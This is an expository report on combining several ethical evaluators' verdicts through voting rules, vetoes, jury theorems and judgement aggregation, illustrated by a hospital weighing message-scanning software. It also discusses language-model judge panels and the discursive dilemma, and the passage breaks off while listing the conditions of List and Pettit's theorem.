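# Combining the verdicts of several ethical evaluators, and whether an institution can be a moral agent

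## Combining ethical verdicts: the task and the terms

Organisations often ask several people or committees to judge the same proposal, each from a different ethical standpoint, and then have to act on a single decision. Researchers study how to combine such judgements in social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that deals with voting and other collective decisions, and in the newer, related field of judgement aggregation. Philosophers separately debate whether a body that decides in this way can hold a judgement, act on it and bear the blame for it.

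Suppose a hospital's patients write to their doctors through an online portal. One patient mentions chest pain halfway through a request for a repeat prescription, and nobody reads the message until Monday. A vendor offers software that would scan every incoming message and alert a nurse when one looks urgent, and the hospital asks three evaluators to judge the proposal. The safety evaluator approves because the software would catch emergencies that staff now read about too late. The privacy evaluator refuses because patients wrote to their doctors and never agreed to have a program read their messages. The justice evaluator worries that the software may miss more emergencies among patients who write in a second language, in which case the people who already have the hardest time getting care would benefit least. The hospital has to decide whether to use the software even though the evaluators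 disagree.

### The vocabulary

An evaluator is a person, committee or program that judges a proposed act from one ethical standpoint, and its verdict is whatever it returns. The profile is the list of all the evaluators' verdicts in one case. Here the profile is "approve", "refuse" and "worried", and the hospital will have to decide what "worried" means before it can count that verdict.

An aggregation rule assigns one collective verdict to every admissible profile. Three evaluators who each answer yes or no can produce eight profiles, and a rule must assign a verdict to each, even the unlikely ones. Since each of the eight can lead to approval or refusal, there are 256 possible rules. Most are unreasonable, such as the rule that approves exactly when the safety evaluator refuses. Majority voting approves in four of the eight profiles, and a rule that requires unanimity for approval approves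 in only one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* defines the agenda as the set of propositions on which everyone has to take a view, together with their negations. If the propositions are "the software is safe enough" (*s*), "it respects patients' privacy" (*p*), "it treats patients fairly" (*j*) and "the hospital may use it" (*d*), the agenda has eight members. An evaluator's answers form a subset of the agenda, called a judgement set. *Basic Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss 2022) calls such a set complete if it contains each proposition or its negation, and consistent if everything in it can be true together.

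Suppose the hospital's policy is that *d* holds exactly when *s*, *p* and *j* all hold. Then *s*, *p* and *j* are the premises and *d* is the conclusion. Of the sixteen ways to answer the four questions, only eight fit the policy, because the answers on the premises fix the answer on the conclusion. An aggregation rule for this agenda is a function F that takes a profile of judgement sets (J₁, …, Jₙ), one per evaluator, and returns a collective judgement set F(J₁, …, Jₙ). Ideally, the collective set is one of the eight that fit the policy.

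### Four forms of verdict

The simplest verdict, approve or refuse, is easy to count but leaves out a lot. The justice evaluator has to turn a worry into a yes or a no, and the hospital can't tell whether a no meant "never" or "not until somebody has tested it on messages from second-language speakers". A rule for combining such verdicts can do little more than count them or give some evaluators a veto.

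An evaluator can instead answer several connected questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a city council that asks its members whether they want a bridge and why, with economic and environmental effects as possible reasons. Unlike plain votes, these answers must also fit together when combined, so it isn't enough for each collective answer to be popular on its own.

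Rankings suit a choice among more than two options. The hospital could scan every message, scan only the messages of patients who opt in, or scan nothing. Suppose the safety evaluator ranks the options in that order, while the privacy and justice evaluators both rank them in reverse. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, study rules that take a profile of rankings and return the winning option or options. Their motivating case is a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, and the rankings come from members of the public, not from specialists in one value. Two of the rules they describe give different results for the hospital. The plurality rule picks the option that the most evaluators ranked first, which is no scanning. The antiplurality rule picks the option that the fewest ranked last, which is opt-in,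 a compromise that a yes-or-no vote on full scanning could not have produced.

Scores also express how much better one option is than another. The safety evaluator might give full scanning 9 out of 10 and the privacy evaluator might give it 3. The average of 6 means something only if a point of safety and a point of privacy measure amounts of the same thing. Whether they do is a question of comparability, the extent to which one evaluator's scores can be meaningfully compared with another's.

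The hospital can always turn scores into a ranking, and a ranking into approvals and refusals by adding a cut-off, but it can't recover the scores from the approvals. The forms are more alike logically than they look. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the theory as a generalisation of social choice theory in which the rule works on judgements of all kinds, not only preferences. A ranking, for instance, is a set of yes-or-no answers to questions like "is opt-in better than full scanning?" The questions are connected, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C can't put C above A. The methods still differ in practice because each form gives the rule different information.

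### Why the evaluators disagree

Evaluators can return conflicting verdicts because they disagree about the facts. Suppose the safety evaluator thinks the software misses one emergency in fifty, whatever language the patient writes in, and the justice evaluator thinks it misses one in ten among patients writing in a second language. At least one of them is wrong. The hospital can find out by running the software on old messages whose outcomes it knows and comparing the error rates, so it shouldn't settle the question by a vote.

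They can also return conflicting verdicts because they were answering different questions. "The software will catch more emergencies" and "patients never agreed to this" can both be true. The safety and privacy evaluators might accept everything in each other's reports and still return opposite verdicts on the proposal, because each report covers only part of what the decision depends on. Further testing will not remove this conflict, and neither evaluator has made a mistake. The hospital lacks a rule for combining the verdicts into a decision, such as requiring the software to pass on all three counts.

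Evaluators can also disagree about weight. Two of them may agree that scanning would save about three lives a year and expose the private messages of forty thousand people to a program, but disagree about which matters more. They agree on both the facts and the question. Some philosophers would say that one of them is still mistaken about value. But the hospital has no test to determine which one, and it has to decide while the philosophical question is still unsettled.

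Most real disputes mix disagreement about facts with disagreement about values. The justice evaluator's worry contains a factual claim about error rates and also a view on how much inequality is tolerable in a tool that helps everyone a little. An aggregation rule can't separate the two because its only input is the verdicts. It gives the same output for "approve, refuse, refuse" whether the refusals came from a misread spreadsheet or from a considered view about privacy. The formal literature doesn't separate them either. Belief merging is a field of computer science that combines conflicting databases or expert opinions into one consistent whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it starts from sources that are independent and equally reliable. Some of its practitioners hold that the same operators can merge goals and norms as well as beliefs. That generality is useful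 in mathematics, but it gives a hospital reason to find out what kind of disagreement it has before it picks a rule.

### Who judges which question

There are two ways to divide the work. Each evaluator can judge only its own question, so that the privacy evaluator has no say on safety. Or every evaluator can judge all the questions, whatever its speciality. The choice can change the outcome even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the three evaluators, asked about everything, would answer like this:

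| | Safe? | Private? | Fair? | May the hospital use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Privacy evaluator | yes | no | yes | no |
| Justice evaluator | yes | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | no |

If every evaluator judges every question and the majority decides each one, the hospital finds the software safe and fair but not private. If each evaluator judges only its own question, the hospital finds the software safe but neither private nor fair. The hospital refuses the software either way, so the two methods differ so far only in the findings it records.

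Suppose the vendor now restricts the software to patients who opt in, and this satisfies all three evaluators about privacy. Under majority voting the hospital approves the software, because the justice evaluator is outvoted two to one on fairness. If each specialist rules only on its own question, the hospital still refuses, because the justice evaluator alone decides fairness and has judged the software unfair. Neither result is obviously right. The safety and privacy evaluators may never have looked at how the software handles a message in broken English, so their votes on fairness may be guesses. But the justice evaluator may also be wrong, and if it rules alone, nobody can correct the error.

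### Separate approvals in practice

American medical research uses both arrangements at once. In a gene transfer trial, researchers put engineered genetic material into human volunteers. The University of Pennsylvania (2023) requires two of its committees to review and approve every such trial before enrolment begins. The institutional review board, or ethics board, protects the volunteers, while the institutional biosafety committee deals with the danger that the material infects staff or spreads.

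The requirement also applies outside Pennsylvania. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, makes it a condition of funding in its guidelines. In slides on biosafety review, NIH (2025) lists both reviews as necessary before any participant enrols. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the guidelines cover all such projects at any organisation that receives NIH support for this type of work, including projects that NIH doesn't fund.

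The two committees divide the work by question. When it explained a 2019 amendment to the guidelines, NIH told biosafety committees to look at matters such as containment, staff training, plans for spills and the potential for shedding (the release of the product from a volunteer's body). It left informed consent to the ethics boards and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The division is not complete, because NIH also said that all three share responsibility for participants' safety. A trial needs every applicable approval before it can start, so either committee can stop it.

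An ethics board organises the work the other way, with one committee judging all the requirements. The Common Rule governs research on human subjects that federal agencies conduct or support. According to the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a reference copy from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a board has at least five members of varied backgrounds and must find that the research meets every requirement on a list. Researchers must minimise the risks to subjects, select subjects equitably and, where appropriate, make adequate provision for privacy. These requirements roughly match the hospital's safety, justice and privacy. Approval takes a majority of the members present, and the regulation prescribes a single vote on the research as a whole rather than a vote on each requirement. The board may invite outside specialists to help with a hard issue,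 but they may not vote.

Under the same regulation, officials of the institution may reject research that the ethics board has approved, but they may not approve research that it hasn't. This is a veto, a power to block without the power to force acceptance. The FDA's regulation contains the same provision, in the eCFR's *Review by institution*. For certain low-risk studies, a single experienced reviewer may act for the board. Under the HHS text, that reviewer may approve the study but may not disapprove it; a refusal requires the full procedure.

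Federal health-privacy rules let either an ethics board or a privacy board approve a waiver when researchers want to use patients' records without each patient's authorisation, according to the regulation as quoted in Emory University's *Waiver or Alteration of HIPAA*. A hospital that holds the records may reasonably rely on the researcher's documentation of a waiver from either body, according to HHS's *Research Uses and Disclosures*. So there may be no third committee to evaluate privacy separately, and the hospital may act on a verdict it had no part in reaching.

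NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would replace the current biosafety guidelines, with comments open until 19 October 2026. Biosafety committees must now approve every experiment that transfers engineered genetic material into a person. The draft's table of changes would limit this requirement to products that can shed, replicate or integrate and products that need riskier handling, and would add trials that deliberately give people certain natural disease-causing microbes. Some gene-transfer trials would therefore lose one of their two local evaluators. The draft would also let one or a few members approve listed classes of lower-risk research on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines forbid.

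None of this would necessarily apply to the message-scanning software. The Common Rule defines research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a hospital that buys a program and turns it on for its own patients is probably not doing that. The hospital would then have to design its own procedure.

### Whose judgement it is

In the example of the hospital with three specialists, before the vendor's concession, the hospital's full verdict is that the software is safe, not private and not fair, and so not permissible. No evaluator was asked for that view, since each ruled only on safety, privacy or fairness. If a patient's heart attack then goes undetected over a weekend, the family will want to know who decided against the software, and it is natural to answer that the hospital did.

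The law accepts that answer. The HHS text defines an institution as any public or private entity, department or agency, and requires each one to give a written assurance that it will comply. Someone with authority to act for the institution and take on the obligations on its behalf must sign the assurance, but the obligations belong to the institution. This settles who answers to the government, but not whether the hospital has a judgement of its own, over and above those of its staff. That is a philosophical question about group attitudes such as group belief.

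To answer whether an institution can be a moral agent, we first need to define the terms. An institution, here, is an organised body whose offices and rules can outlast the people who fill them. An agent is something that has beliefs and aims and acts on them, and a group agent is an organised group that does so in its own right. A moral agent is an agent that can be held responsible because it can grasp moral reasons and act on them. A hospital is an institution, but it could have an excellent rule for combining ethical verdicts and still be neither a group agent nor a moral agent, just as a well-run election produces a result without making the electorate an agent.

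## Approve-or-refuse votes, vetoes and their error rates

The simplest way to combine approvals and refusals is to count them. A quota rule accepts a proposal when at least a fixed number of evaluators approve it. With three evaluators, the hospital can set the quota at one, two (majority voting) or three (unanimity). Under a quota of one, the scanning software passes in seven of the eight possible profiles and fails only when all three evaluators refuse it.

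An approval quota also determines how many refusals block a proposal. With n evaluators and an approval quota of q, that number is n − q + 1, so when approval needs all three votes, one refusal is enough. A higher quota makes approvals harder and refusals easier. This doesn't make the hospital more careful in general, because a refusal can also hurt people, such as the patient whose report of chest pain goes unread until Monday.

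The hospital also has to decide how to count an evaluator who abstains, like the worried justice evaluator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* writes an approval as 1, a refusal as −1 and an abstention as 0, and defines majority rule by the sign of the sum. If safety approves, privacy refuses and justice abstains, the sum is zero, a tie. Under a quota of two approvals, the same three answers produce a refusal. American ethics boards need approval from a majority of the members present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

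### May's theorem

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule returns a result for every possible profile of votes.
- Anonymity: if the evaluators swap votes among themselves, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every evaluator reverses its vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some evaluators switch towards an option and nobody switches away from it, a result in favour of that option stands, and a tie becomes a win for it.

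The proof is short for three evaluators. By anonymity, only the number of approvals matters. By neutrality, two approvals must give the opposite result to one approval, or both must give a tie. They can't both give a tie, because a tie would then remain a tie when an evaluator switched from refusal to approval, which would violate positive responsiveness. Nor can one approval win and two lose, because the same switch would then turn a win into a loss, which would also violate positive responsiveness. So two approvals must win and one must lose. Three approvals must also win, since another switch to approval can't undo a win, and by neutrality zero approvals must lose, so the rule is majority rule.

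May's theorem supports majority rule only where all four of its conditions are reasonable. In the hospital, at least two of them are doubtful.

A neutral voting rule treats "use the software" and "don't use it" alike. Requiring unanimity for approval favours "don't use it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that demanding a supermajority for only one option violates neutrality, but that a presumption in favour of the other option can justify this, as the presumption of innocence does in a jury trial. A hospital may presume against the software because it thinks anyone who wants to do something new with patients' messages has to make the case for it.

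Anonymity makes the evaluators interchangeable, but the hospital appointed them because they know different things. A refusal from the evaluator who read the vendor's data contract may deserve more attention than one from an evaluator who didn't.

A committee might try to treat approval and refusal equally by requiring unanimity for either. A two-to-one vote either way then leaves the matter undecided, so the rule violates positive responsiveness. In practice, the software stays off until the committee decides, so the hospital still has a presumption against it.

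### Weights and vetoes

Giving some evaluators more votes than others is the obvious way to drop anonymity, but it can leave every decision unchanged. Suppose the hospital thinks safety matters most. It gives the safety evaluator a weight of 3 and the privacy and justice evaluators 2 each, and it approves the software when the approving evaluators' weights total at least 4, just over half of 7. No evaluator reaches 4 alone, but any two do, since safety and either of the others total 5, and privacy and justice total 4. The rule is therefore the same as unweighted majority voting, and all three evaluators have equal power.

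The same weights have very different effects under other quotas:

| Quota (weights 3, 2, 2) | Approvals that suffice | Power of the safety evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | any one | same as the others |
| 3 | safety alone, or the other two together | can approve alone, can't block alone |
| 4 | any two | same as the others |
| 5 | safety and one other | can block alone, can't approve alone |
| 6 or 7 | all three | same as the others |

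Weights can even leave an evaluator with no influence. With weights of 3, 3 and 1 and a quota of 6, a proposal passes exactly when both evaluators with weight 3 approve it, so the third evaluator's vote never changes the decision. A weighted rule is therefore better understood by listing the groups of evaluators that can pass a proposal than by looking at the weights.

In the row for a quota of 5, the safety evaluator has a veto, and under unanimity every evaluator has one. The hospital could also give a veto to the privacy evaluator alone by requiring its approval and that of at least one other evaluator. A veto suits a requirement that the hospital won't trade off against anything else. Unanimity also keeps the accepted answers consistent when evaluators vote on several connected questions, whereas majority voting can lead to inconsistent answers.

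The drawback of a veto is that every mistaken refusal by its holder stands. A voting rule also takes no account of the grounds for a refusal, so the privacy evaluator might block the software because it distrusts the accuracy figures, which are not its subject. A hospital can reduce this problem by limiting each veto to stated grounds and asking for written reasons, but then somebody has to judge those reasons.

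### Error rates when everyone answers the same question

The right quota depends partly on how often evaluators make each kind of mistake. Suppose for now that all three evaluators answer one factual question, whether the software catches at least 95% of emergencies. The proposal is sound if it does. Each evaluator wrongly refuses 10% of sound proposals and wrongly approves 20% of unsound ones. Their errors are independent within each group, so one evaluator's mistake doesn't change the chance that the others are mistaken.

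Majority voting refuses a sound proposal when at least two of the three evaluators err. Exactly two can err in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, and all three err with probability 0.1³, so the hospital wrongly refuses 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%, of sound proposals. Each evaluator errs on an unsound proposal with probability 0.2, so a majority wrongly approves 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, of unsound proposals. Under unanimity, the hospital approves a proposal only if all three evaluators approve it. It therefore wrongly refuses 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, of sound proposals and wrongly approves 0.2³, or 0.8%, of unsound ones.

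| Rule | Sound proposals wrongly refused | Unsound proposals wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 10% | 20% |
| Any one approval | 0.1% | 48.8% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Unanimity | 27.1% | 0.8% |

Majority voting produces fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong refusals than a single evaluator. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates wrong approvals but refuses more than a quarter of the good proposals, and that share rises as the panel grows. With seven such evaluators, each holding a veto, the hospital would refuse 52% of good proposals.

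The choice between majority and unanimity depends on how bad each mistake is and what share of proposals are sound. Moving from majority to unanimity raises the rate of wrong refusals among sound proposals by 24.3 percentage points and lowers the rate of wrong approvals among unsound ones by 9.6 points. If half of all proposals are sound, unanimity is better only when a wrong approval is more than 2.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal (24.3 divided by 9.6). If four in five are sound, a wrong approval has to be about ten times as bad. It may well be that bad for a program that might move a heart attack patient to the bottom of the queue without anyone noticing, but probably not for one that only adds alerts to the reading that nurses already do.

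### When each evaluator answers a different question

None of these figures applies to the hospital's actual panel, whose members judge safety, privacy and justice. Majority voting reduced errors in the example because each vote was evidence about the same fact, so two correct votes could outweigh a wrong one. On the hospital's panel, an approval on safety is no evidence about privacy, so it can't correct a wrong vote on privacy.

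Suppose the privacy evaluator discovers that the vendor copies patients' messages and sells them to advertisers, and the hospital's lawyers confirm it. The safety and justice evaluators accept the finding, but neither was asked about privacy. They approve the software because it catches emergencies and works equally well for second-language speakers. Under majority voting, the hospital adopts it by two votes to one, even though everyone involved knows that the vendor sells patients' messages.

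The earlier table is badly misleading when each evaluator judges a different requirement. The hospital's policy forbids a proposal that is safe and fair but violates privacy. With the same individual error rates and independence as before, the safety and justice evaluators each approve such a proposal with probability 0.9, and the privacy evaluator mistakenly approves it with probability 0.2. The probability that at least two approve is 0.9 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 84.6%, compared with 10.4% when all three judged the same question. More accurate evaluators make the result worse, because if all three were perfect, majority voting would approve this proposal every time.

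Requiring unanimity suits a policy that treats all three requirements as necessary, but it protects patients much less than the 0.8% in the table suggests. It approves the privacy-violating proposal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 16.2%, because only one of the three evaluators was checking for the violation. It still refuses 27.1% of permissible proposals.

A hospital with enough money could assign three evaluators to each question, decide each question by majority vote, and approve a proposal only if all three answers are yes. With nine independent evaluators of the same quality, it would wrongly refuse 8.2% of permissible proposals and wrongly approve 9.8% of those that violate only privacy. Both error rates are lower than with one specialist per question. Extra evaluators help when they judge the same question, but mostly add refusals when each has a separate question and veto.

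Voters who share a question but hold different evidence have similar problems. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, considers organisations that apply the same published rule, for example on which electronic parts may fly in a spacecraft, but each have private test records showing where the rule is wrong for their own cases. They need a way to accept or reject one another's proposed corrections. A pilot with invented data tested majority voting, unanimity and vetoes, and each failed differently. Majority voting passed a change that harmed one party, with the votes of two parties it didn't affect. Unanimity let a mistaken party block a correct fix in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases with noisy records. Vetoes let one party work out another's confidential limit almost exactly, by making a series of proposals and watching which ones the other blocked. Vetoes also failed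 to catch a party that misreported its own correction, since the false value was still better than no change.

O'Hare replaces voting with a neutral body that tests each proposal on cases with known answers, but concedes that no such collection of cases exists yet for any application he knows of. His evidence is thin for this report's purposes because it comes from one author at a consultancy, and the voters are firms with test records, not evaluators with different values. But majority voting failed in the same way as it did at the hospital, with two voters who had nothing at stake on a question outvoting the one who did.

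### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared mistakes

When evaluators answer the same question, the classic argument for adding more of them is a theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes competence, meaning that each voter has the same probability p of voting correctly, whichever answer is right, and that p is greater than one half. It also assumes independence, meaning that the votes are statistically independent given the correct answer. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

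If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 90.1% of the time. The effect reverses when voters are worse than chance. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right only 35.2% of the time, and larger groups converge on the wrong answer.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption behind all results of this kind. The question "Does the software miss more emergencies among second-language speakers?" has an objectively correct answer. Whether "Is an earlier warning worth the loss of privacy?" has one depends on one's views about ethics, and even someone who thinks it does needs a reason to believe that each evaluator is more likely than not to find it.

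Dietrich and Spiekermann also argue that competence and independence are hard to satisfy together. If every evaluator relies on the vendor's own test report, a misleading report tends to make them all err together, so their votes across many proposals aren't independent. An analyst can restore independence by looking only at cases with the same kind of report. But among cases with misleading reports, each evaluator is probably wrong more often than right, so competence fails. They conclude that the claim that huge groups are infallible depends on unjustified premises, but that the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable still holds.

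A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of how much shared mistakes cost. For k evaluators whose errors have a mean pairwise correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of k independent measurements has 1/k of the variance of a single one. If every pair has correlation r, the fraction rises to (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, and the effective number is the number of independent measurements whose average would vary that much. It falls from k when there is no correlation to 1 when correlation is perfect. For any r above zero, it cannot exceed 1/r, however many evaluators the hospital hires.

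The correlation here is between the evaluators' errors. Two good evaluators will agree most of the time because both are usually right, and that agreement is harmless.

Suppose that the three evaluators who judge the same question all copy a single source on a random half of the proposals, and that this source has their usual error rates. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5 and the effective number of votes is 1.5. Unanimity now wrongly approves 10.4% of unsound proposals (half of 20% plus half of 0.8%), thirteen times the figure for independent evaluators, and still wrongly refuses 18.6% of sound ones. The hospital loses most of the protection that a unanimity rule gives against unsound proposals, but most of the rule's wrongful refusals remain. This is also a reason to collect verdicts before the evaluators discuss the case, even if the discussion is useful afterwards.

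### A panel of nine language models

An organisation that wants many evaluators cheaply may use language models, the programs behind chatbots, and hope that models from different companies make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models. In the main task, language inference, a model read two sentences and said whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item, and treated the majority label as correct.

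On the main dataset the mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges amounted to 2.18 effective votes. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, after allowing for some items being harder than others. That panel was right about 94% of the time. On the other two inference datasets the real panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

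Unanimous agreement was weak evidence. The nine models all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02%. This matters for the unanimity rule, which relies on evaluators rarely all being wrong at once.

Using models from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than pairs from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Most of the panel's benefit came from the first five judges, and removing one model made the majority verdict more accurate.

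Kohli found the same pattern on a further task, in which the models judged which of two responses was better, with 1.99 effective votes and a panel 2.8 points behind its best member. The result covers language inference and preference, not ethics, so 2.18 is not an estimate of the effective size of an ethics panel. The main dataset also consists of sentences on which people often disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings. An organisation can identify the best single judge only if it already has items with known answers. Without them, a panel may still be a sensible hedge against picking a bad one. Newer models may also err in less similar ways. The method does carry over to ethics. A hospital could run its proposed evaluators on past cases with known outcomes, correlate their errors, and calculate how many effective votes they provide before it relies on their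 agreement.

### Weighting evaluators by estimated reliability

Counting evaluators equally seems to waste information if some are better than others. Probability theory gives an ideal weight of log(p / (1 − p)) to an evaluator who is right with probability p, provided that the evaluators are independent and each one's accuracy is known and is the same for sound and unsound proposals. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, enough to outvote five of them.

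Usually nobody knows how accurate each evaluator is. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate this without an answer key. The procedure starts with provisional answers, such as the majority verdict on each case. It compares each evaluator's verdicts with those answers to estimate how often that evaluator makes each kind of mistake. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to the evaluators who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

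The method can't create independent opinions the panel doesn't have. When Kohli applied it to the nine models, accuracy on the main dataset fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. On the dataset where it worked best, it closed about a tenth of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy, which does use the answer key, raised accuracy on the main dataset only to 72.2%.

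Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, applied the idea to 42,501 everyday moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Several language models scored each one from 0 to 1 for moral acceptability under five headings: justice, virtue, duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and common sense. The researchers' version of the estimation procedure combines the scores into a single probability that the act is acceptable, giving more influence to models whose scores are steady and distinguish clearly between acceptable and unacceptable acts.

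Reliability weighting can limit the influence of an unreliable model better than a plain average can. When the researchers added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, the plain average moved so far that it agreed more closely with the fake model than with any real one. The reliability-weighted result was largely unaffected.

Yuan and colleagues then retrained Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta that strayed from the consensus, by adjusting how it represents the words for duty-based ethics and utilitarianism. Its agreement with the collective view on duty-based ethics rose from 38 to 59 on a 100-point scale. Retraining failed with a panel of only Llama models, whose judgments differed so much that the retrained model ended up further from the consensus. The researchers take this as a sign that the method doesn't create agreement where there is none.

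They acknowledge having no correct answers to check against, and say they seek "coherence over correctness". They also distinguish a plausible minority view from a real misunderstanding. But their procedure selects models for retraining by how far each one departs from the consensus, and a model can differ because it is the only one that is right.

The hospital's privacy evaluator could easily end up in that position. Suppose the three evaluators vote on a hundred proposals. The privacy evaluator refuses thirty because of real violations, and the other two, which don't look for violations, approve all hundred. The estimation procedure starts from the majority's verdicts, so it counts thirty mistaken refusals by the privacy evaluator and no mistakes by the others. It then lowers the privacy evaluator's weight. This doesn't change the provisional answers, so the estimates settle. The privacy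 evaluator was right in all thirty disputes, but the procedure rates it the least reliable of the three and gives its later refusals less weight.

The hospital can easily avoid part of this mistake by comparing evaluators only with others who answered the same question, and by measuring their reliability on cases whose answers it learned in some other way, such as through an audit of whether the vendor sold patients' messages. But an audit can't establish how much privacy is worth giving up for an earlier warning, so on that question a reliability score only measures how often an evaluator agrees with its colleagues.

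## Why majority voting on connected questions can contradict itself

Majority voting can go wrong even when every evaluator's own answers are perfectly consistent. Suppose the hospital asks all three evaluators about safety, privacy, fairness and the final decision. Its policy is still that it may use the scanning software if and only if the software is safe, private and fair. Each evaluator finds a fault on its own question and nothing wrong elsewhere:

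| | Safe? | Private? | Fair? | May the hospital use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | no | yes | yes | no |
| Privacy evaluator | yes | no | yes | no |
| Justice evaluator | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each evaluator's row fits the policy, but the majority's row doesn't. The hospital finds the software safe, private and fair, each by two votes to one, but also finds unanimously that it may not use the software.

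A panel of specialists is quite likely to vote like this, because each one examines its own question most closely. The votes are the same whether the three objections are correct or overcautious. If all three are correct, the software fails on every question, and each majority has overruled the only evaluator who noticed the fault. If all three specialists are overcautious about their own fields, the software is fine and the panel was wrong to refuse it unanimously.

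The contradiction is possible because three majorities may not share a member. Any two majorities on the same panel always share at least one, so if each accepts a proposition, at least one evaluator accepts both. If that evaluator is consistent, the two propositions can't contradict each other. In the table, a different pair of evaluators forms the majority on each premise, and no evaluator accepts all three propositions.

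According to *Judgment aggregation: a short introduction* (List, 2008), majority voting can produce an inconsistent result whenever the agenda has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. The propositions in such a set can't all be true together, but removing any one makes the rest consistent. The hospital's agenda has such a set with four members: "safe", "private", "fair" and "the hospital may not use it".

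Many profiles lead to this contradiction. Each evaluator has eight admissible judgement sets, so three evaluators can produce 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 profiles. In 64 of them, a majority accepts each of the three premises. A majority also accepts the conclusion in only 22 of those 64, when at most one evaluator objects to any premise. In the other 42, a majority rejects the conclusion, which contradicts the majority verdicts on the premises. Real evaluators don't answer at random, so these counts don't predict how often the contradiction will occur, but the hospital can't dismiss it as a fluke.

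### From the doctrinal paradox to the discursive dilemma

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French mathematician Poisson seems to have noticed a similar problem in 1837, and the Italian legal theorist Vacca noted it again in 1921. Modern work began in 1986, when the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied courts with several judges.

In their standard example, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both premises, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant did what the contract forbade. The defendant is liable if the court votes on each premise and draws the conclusion, but wins if it votes directly on liability. Kornhauser later named this conflict the doctrinal paradox, after the legal doctrine that connects the questions.

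The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). A man convicted of murder was entitled to a new trial if his confession had been coerced and its use in court had not been harmless. Five justices held that the confession was coerced, and five held that its use was not harmless, but only four held both views. Justice Kennedy didn't think the confession was coerced, but he accepted the majority's finding on that question and provided the fifth vote for a new trial. If he had voted on the outcome according to his own views, the conviction would have stood.

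The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that the problem, which he called the discursive dilemma, can arise in any group that reasons from shared premises to a decision, not only in courts. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employee-owners deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so their votes form the same pattern as the hospital's.

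List and Pettit also point out that a group's decisions can become inconsistent over time. A political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may have supported each earlier decision, and a majority may still oppose the cuts that would pay for them.

Kornhauser and Sager saw the difficulty as a choice between two ways of running a court. List and Pettit describe a more general conflict. A group can decide each question by a majority vote on that question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its answers consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

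### List and Pettit's theorem

Replacing majority voting with some other way of counting votes doesn't remove the conflict. List and Pettit proved this for any group of two or more evaluators whose agenda contains two propositions without internal logical structure, their conjunction, and the negations of all three. On such an agenda, no aggregation rule meets all of these conditions:

- Universal domain, as in May's theorem: the hospital can't exclude a profile of complete and consistent answers, such as the one in the table, just because it is awkward.
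- Anonymity, also as in May's theorem: the privacy evaluator's answer on privacy counts no more than anyone else's.
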